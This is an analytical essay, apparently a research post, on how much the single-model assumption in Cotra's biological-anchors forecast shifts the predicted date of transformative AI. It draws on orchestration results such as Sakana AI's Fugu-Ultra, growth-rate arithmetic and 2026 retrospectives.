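Sakana AI also tested Fugu-Ultra on an AI research task in which an agent repeatedly edits a small training program and keeps the changes that reduce the trained model's error. After 123 experiments, the error averaged 0.9774 with Fugu-Ultra (standard deviation 0.0019) and 0.9781 with the best single model (standard deviation 0.0011). With only three runs each, that difference could easily be due to chance. Fugu-Ultra had a larger lead in writing a program to work out the reading order of old Japanese letters, scoring 0.776 against 0.642 for the best single model, but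 that test used only 25 pages.

### New models and new combinations

Sakana AI compares Fugu-Ultra's improvement in coding to that of a new generation of models. Its strongest evidence that combining existing models can advance the frontier is *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (September 2026). It reports that the second version of Fugu-Ultra scored best or joint best on five of eight benchmarks, although its pool of models did not include Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. On a test of reading charts, the second version scored 48.3, compared with 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Claude Opus 5.

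If other evaluators find the same, a group of models will have beaten a leading model that wasn't among them. That is closer to a counterexample to the single-model assumption than any result from the experiments with teams. But Sakana AI chose the benchmarks, and one of the five is its own internal test. Even with three models left out of the pool, the rest may have been expensive to train. Critics of Sakana AI's claim to independence made a related point when the first version came out. They said the system depends on whatever models are in its pool, including proprietary ones such as Claude Opus (The Decoder, 2026).

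New general models also improve the systems that combine them. Anthropic published its documentation for Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, and by June the model was one of Fugu-Ultra's main workers. Google DeepMind expects AlphaEvolve to improve as language models do, and its *AlphaEvolve* (2026) still calls the system "Gemini-powered" a year after launch. An orchestrator can therefore outperform every model it uses and still owe most of its year-to-year progress to new training runs. To separate the effect of better orchestration from that of better models, Sakana AI could keep the June pool fixed and measure how long improving the orchestrator lets the system keep up with newly released models.

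### What companies choose to build

The make-up of these systems is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies that sell general models have a reason to build around them. Google probably wouldn't run AlphaEvolve on Claude, even if Claude were better at it. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that the whole industry is organised around single models. Companies use scaling laws to work out how to improve one model, public benchmarks rank models one at a time, and a top rank attracts customers and investment. They think that teams of models that reason in different ways would be better at producing breakthroughs, but developers have had little incentive to test this. In Fast Company's *The AI industry’s massive bet on transformer models may not be enough*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel similarly complains that companies are "betting everything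 on copying GPT".

Sakana AI has the opposite incentive. It sells orchestration, and it says that the most capable AI will never be "a single monolithic model". But in June, when it wanted the best possible performance, it named three of the largest companies' general models as workers, rather than a collection of narrow ones. Its later Fugu Max uses many open and specialised models, and sends each task to the leanest one that can do it. Sakana AI mainly advertises Fugu Max's price, which it says is two to six times lower than that of elite models, with performance "within striking distance" of theirs.

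This suggests that general models dominate for reasons other than their makers' preferences. But Sakana AI could choose only among models that already existed, and companies had spent far more on training general models than on training specialists to work together. None of these systems shows whether a developer would do better or worse by spending the budget of a leading general model on twenty specialists.

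## How much the single-model assumption changes the forecast date

A good scaffold or a set of specialised models might lower the training requirement by some factor g. How many years that saves depends on how quickly developers' effective compute is growing. Let d be the number of times a year that S × H × G, the product of spending, hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency, doubles. Cutting the requirement from R₀ to R₀/g saves log₂(g) doublings, so the forecast date moves earlier by

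log₂(g) / d years.

For example, a factor of 8 is three doublings. If the product doubles twice a year, developers can afford the smaller run a year and a half sooner.

The formula assumes that growth is steady and that the factor g applies to every value in the forecaster's distribution for R₀, so the whole distribution shifts down and the median date moves with it. A forecaster who thinks a tenfold gain has only an even chance of being real should move the median roughly half as far as one who is certain of it.

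### With the growth rates of 2020

On Cotra's assumptions, hardware price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, spending every two and algorithmic efficiency about every 2.5. Doublings add when the quantities multiply, so

d = 1/2.5 + 1/2 + 1/2.5 = 1.3 doublings a year.

A factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings, which take 2.6 years at this rate, so it moves Cotra's median from 2052 to 2049. A factor of 5 moves the median 1.8 years earlier, and a factor of 20 moves it 3.3 years earlier. Most published estimates of what scaffolds and similar additions contribute are factors of about this size.

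Moving the curve 2.6 years earlier also changes the probabilities only modestly. Cotra's probability rises by about two percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, so the shift adds about five points for any year in that period.

Once spending reaches Cotra's ceiling, improvements in hardware and algorithms still double effective compute about 0.8 times a year. At that rate, a compute requirement 10 times lower would be met about four years sooner. The same reduction saves more time when compute grows more slowly.

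Davidson's dates for Cotra's method show the same slowdown. Raising the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁶ FLOP delays transformative AI by seven years, which implies 1.4 doublings a year. Raising it by another factor of 1,000 adds twelve years, or 0.8 doublings a year. The slowdown comes around 2050, and a lower requirement moves Cotra's median back into the faster period. Lowering the requirement by a factor of 10 therefore probably brings the median forward by closer to three years than four.

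### With current growth rates

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. This figure already includes growth in spending and improvements in hardware. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which together give about 5.2. Multiplying all three figures would count the same growth twice.

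The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, all about 3–4× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, which is a cautious figure, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A factor of 10 in effective compute then shifts the forecast date by only about ten months. The shift is seven months if algorithms improve tenfold a year, and it falls from twelve months to five as the assumed rate rises from twofold to fiftyfold. The size of the shift is therefore fairly well determined despite the uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress.

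| Reduction in the requirement | 2020 rates | 2020 rates, spending level | Current rates | Current rates, spending level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.8 years | 1.3 years | 0.3 years | 0.5 years |
| 5 times | 1.8 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 2.6 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 20 times | 3.3 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 5.1 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 |

The last column may apply fairly soon. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, half as fast as the compute used in leading training runs. The largest runs therefore take a growing share of the world's new AI chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up the whole build-out would require dramatic economic changes. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision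 of Davidson's simulation, projects that the current pace will last only until around 2030.

If spending stops growing, the figures in that column are probably too low, because some algorithmic gains appear only when developers also train on more compute. In the extreme case where only hardware keeps improving, a factor of 10 changes the forecast date by nearly six years.

At current growth rates, the assumption shifts the forecast date by fewer years than it did in 2020, but by a larger share of the time remaining. In 2020, a shift of 2.6 years was 8% of the wait until 2052. For someone who now expects transformative AI in 2030, a shift of ten months is about a fifth of the wait.

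### Fifty specialised models

Suppose fifty specialised models could together do the work of one general model, and each takes a hundredth as much compute to train. Training all fifty then takes half as much compute as training the general model. If one developer has to supply the compute for all fifty, the requirement falls by a factor of 2 and the forecast date moves less than a year earlier at 2020 rates. If only the size of the largest run matters, the requirement falls by a factor of 100 and the date moves about five years earlier.

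If each of n models costs a fraction s of the cost of training the single general model, the gain is 1/(ns) when total spending is the limit and 1/s when the size of the largest run is the limit. Some cases fall in between.

| Who trains the fifty models | Reduction in what each developer must afford | Shift at 2020 rates | Shift at current rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 2 times | 0.8 years | 3 months |
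| Five developers, ten models each | 10 times | 2.6 years | 10 months |
| Fifty developers, one model each | 100 times | 5.1 years | 20 months |

The choice can even determine whether there is any saving. If each model cost a twentieth as much as the general model, all fifty would cost two and a half times as much as the general model. A single developer would spend less by training the general model, but fifty developers training one model each could still reach transformative AI 3.3 years earlier.

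Cotra's spending ceiling applies to a project's total budget. She imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme or larger, spending 1% of GDP a year for five years, with a fifth of the money going to the final training run. A forecaster who keeps that assumption should count all fifty models against the same project's budget, which gives the factor of 2. Spreading the training over several years doesn't help much. When effective compute grows about 2.5 times a year, the project could do only about 70% as much training in all earlier years combined as in the latest one.

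The largest training run is the right limit when each model pays for itself. If the general run costs $1 billion, each specialist costs $10 million, which quite small companies can afford. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the Chinese company MiniMax spent about $18 million training one video model. Its entire research compute budget for a year was $141 million, so it could not have paid for the general run.

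The size of the largest run can also be the limit for physical reasons, if a run has to fit in one data centre. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3 times a year, which is slower than the growth in training compute. A company might then be able to afford a bigger run but have no site large enough for it, even though fifty small runs would fit easily into its existing sites.

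Neither limit accounts for the cost of research. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, compared with 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. These are shares of spending, not of FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

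If a developer that divided its spending as OpenAI does halved the cost of its final runs and changed nothing else, its total cost would fall by about 5%. At 2020 rates, that would bring the forecast date forward by three weeks. The saving would be larger if experiments on small models were also cheaper, which seems likely. But fifty models trained on different data might need fifty lines of research, which could eliminate the saving.

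A developer's total compute and the size of its largest training run can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, although GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

A forecaster should therefore start with the total, and switch to the largest run only if they can explain who would train the other models and why. The factor of 100 is best read as the most that specialisation could save in this example. It also depends on fifty companies happening to train models that fit together, without anyone paying to make them fit.

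### Other uncertainties in the forecast

These shifts are small compared with the range of Cotra's estimates of R₀, which spans 22 orders of magnitude. Moving from her short-horizon hypothesis to her medium-horizon one multiplies the horizon by 1,000, which delays the forecast date by 7.7 years at 2020 rates.

Errors in the growth rates can matter even more, because they build up every year, whereas a fixed gain from a scaffold counts once. In Cotra's calculation, the trends had to close a gap of nearly eight orders of magnitude after 2025, or about 26 doublings. At 1.3 doublings a year, that takes 20 years, before allowing for any levelling off. If algorithms improve threefold each year and her other inputs stay the same, d rises to 2.5 doublings a year and the gap closes in ten and a half years. Correcting that one input brings the forecast date forward by nearly four times as much as a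 tenfold gain from a scaffold does.

*Takeoff speeds update* provides a rough check on the formula. It estimates that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and on that basis lowers the requirement for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. In the original simulation, this moved full automation eight years earlier, from 2040 to 2032, while the formula gives a shift of nine and a half years. With Epoch AI's faster growth rates, the same change moved the date six years earlier, from late 2034 to late 2028. The formula gives only three and a half years in this case, probably because growth in the simulation slows before 2034.

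The requirement in that revision also depends less on the single-model assumption than Cotra's did. It starts from what companies could do with real AI systems, whose abilities come partly from their scaffolds. Applying a further factor of 10 for scaffolds would therefore count some of the gain twice.

### What the 2026 retrospectives blame

By February 2026, Cotra's median looked about twenty years too late, and Scott Alexander tried to explain why in Astral Codex Ten. He mainly blamed her underestimate of algorithmic progress. He also pointed out that she left out the growing length of training runs, a smaller error that also made her forecast too late. He did not list the single-model assumption among the reasons.

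Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mostly from one paper, which measured how much less compute it took in 2019 to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The compute required had halved every 16 months. Alexander says later research found that progress is much slower on easy tasks like this one than at the frontier. Cotra instead assumed slower progress than the paper had measured, with a halving time of between two and three years.

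Cotra assumed a halving time longer than 16 months partly because a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control before its compute requirement fell by half. That concern applies much more naturally to one model that has to do everything than to several that divide the work. The single-model assumption may therefore have contributed to the error after all, through the halving time. With a halving time of 16 months, d would have been 1.65 and the gap of 26 doublings would have closed about four years sooner. Cotra also had other reasons for the adjustment, so the assumption can account for only part of those four years.

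Alexander comes closest to addressing the single-model assumption when he discusses horizons. He doubts that AI will need a planning horizon of years, because most projects can be split into shorter pieces. A chain of people who each stay for less than a year can still do valuable work, and a chain of agents could presumably do the same. But he thinks the choice of horizon made little difference to the forecast, since the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel and the middle one alone gives nearly the same date.

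A reply posted the same month, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, disputes his explanation. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Earlier GPT models each took about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4. Capability therefore grew faster than would be expected from training compute alone.

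R₀ leaves out test-time compute, just as it leaves out the computation that scaffolds use after training. Test-time compute is still compatible with the single-model assumption, because the extra thinking runs on one set of weights. One commenter estimated that it had provided about two years of progress almost for free, but expected little more from it because long runs soon cost more than hiring people. At the 10.7-fold annual growth that Alexander reports, two years of progress corresponds to a factor of about 115. If the commenter is right, omitting test-time compute mattered more than omitting most of the scaffolds that researchers have measured.

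The reply objects mainly to the method. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel. It fails when one of the guesses is unrelated to the quantity it is meant to estimate, and averaging several anchors doesn't help if the process that produced them is unsound. On this view, correcting the forecast for the single-model assumption would be pointless, because the original number was uninformative.

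David Schneider-Joseph, whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, found a more specific fault in Cotra's estimate that AI models were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She based it partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She would have reached much the same figure 20 years earlier or later, so it is weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020. By her own trend, algorithms improve 256-fold in 20 years. An error of that size in the starting point would move the forecast date by about six years, more than twice as much as a tenfold gain from a scaffold.

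Cotra had already raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35% in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She cited a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the prospect of training on short tasks, and surprisingly fast progress.

None of these critics names the single-model assumption as a source of error, which is mild evidence that it was not a large one. The evidence is only mild because they were not looking for the assumption's effect, and they were comparing the forecast with newer forecasts, not with the date when transformative AI arrived. The arithmetic is consistent with a small effect, since moving the median by twenty years at 1.3 doublings a year would take a gain of nearly eight orders of magnitude.

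### When the assumption would matter much more

The shifts in the table assume a fixed gain, but a scaffold might help a stronger model more. Suppose the gain is 10 for a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP and doubles with every tenfold increase in training compute. If an unaided model needs 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, an agent needs about 3 × 10³¹. The gain at that scale is roughly 900, which shifts the forecast date by 7.6 years instead of 2.6 at 2020 rates, and by two and a half years at current rates.

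Some improvements in training methods can save more compute at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which a modern transformer, the architecture of today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but that is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment.

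Nobody has measured such a curve for scaffolds. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that fairly simple improvements to scaffolds would make current models significantly more useful, so the gains have not run out yet. But newer models can also do by themselves what many scaffolds did for their predecessors. If the gain halved rather than doubled with every tenfold increase in compute, it would vanish before 10²⁹ FLOP and the forecast date would not change.

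Scaffolds could also keep improving while the model stays fixed. If better scaffolds added half a doubling a year to Cotra's 1.3, the 26-doubling gap would close in about 14.5 years instead of 20. A steady trend like this would bring the forecast date forward by more than a one-time 100-fold gain, and a forecaster who measured today's best scaffold only once would miss it.

The formula fails if developers can never afford a large enough single model. Suppose spending, hardware and algorithms all reach their limits when a developer can afford the equivalent of 10³⁶ FLOP, and the single model needs 10³⁷. Then d falls to zero and the single model never arrives. Several developers sharing the work could still afford fifty specialised models that each need 10³⁵ FLOP, so transformative AI could arrive even though the single-model forecast gives no date.

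Cotra's calculation gives a 22% chance that developers still can't afford the single model in 2100. If other routes succeeded in a quarter of those cases, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 would rise from 78% to about 84%, but the median would not move. The median would move substantially only for someone who thinks single models will probably level off below the transformative threshold, as Yudkowsky expected of GPT models. For that forecaster, the cost of training one sufficient model is almost no help in predicting the date.
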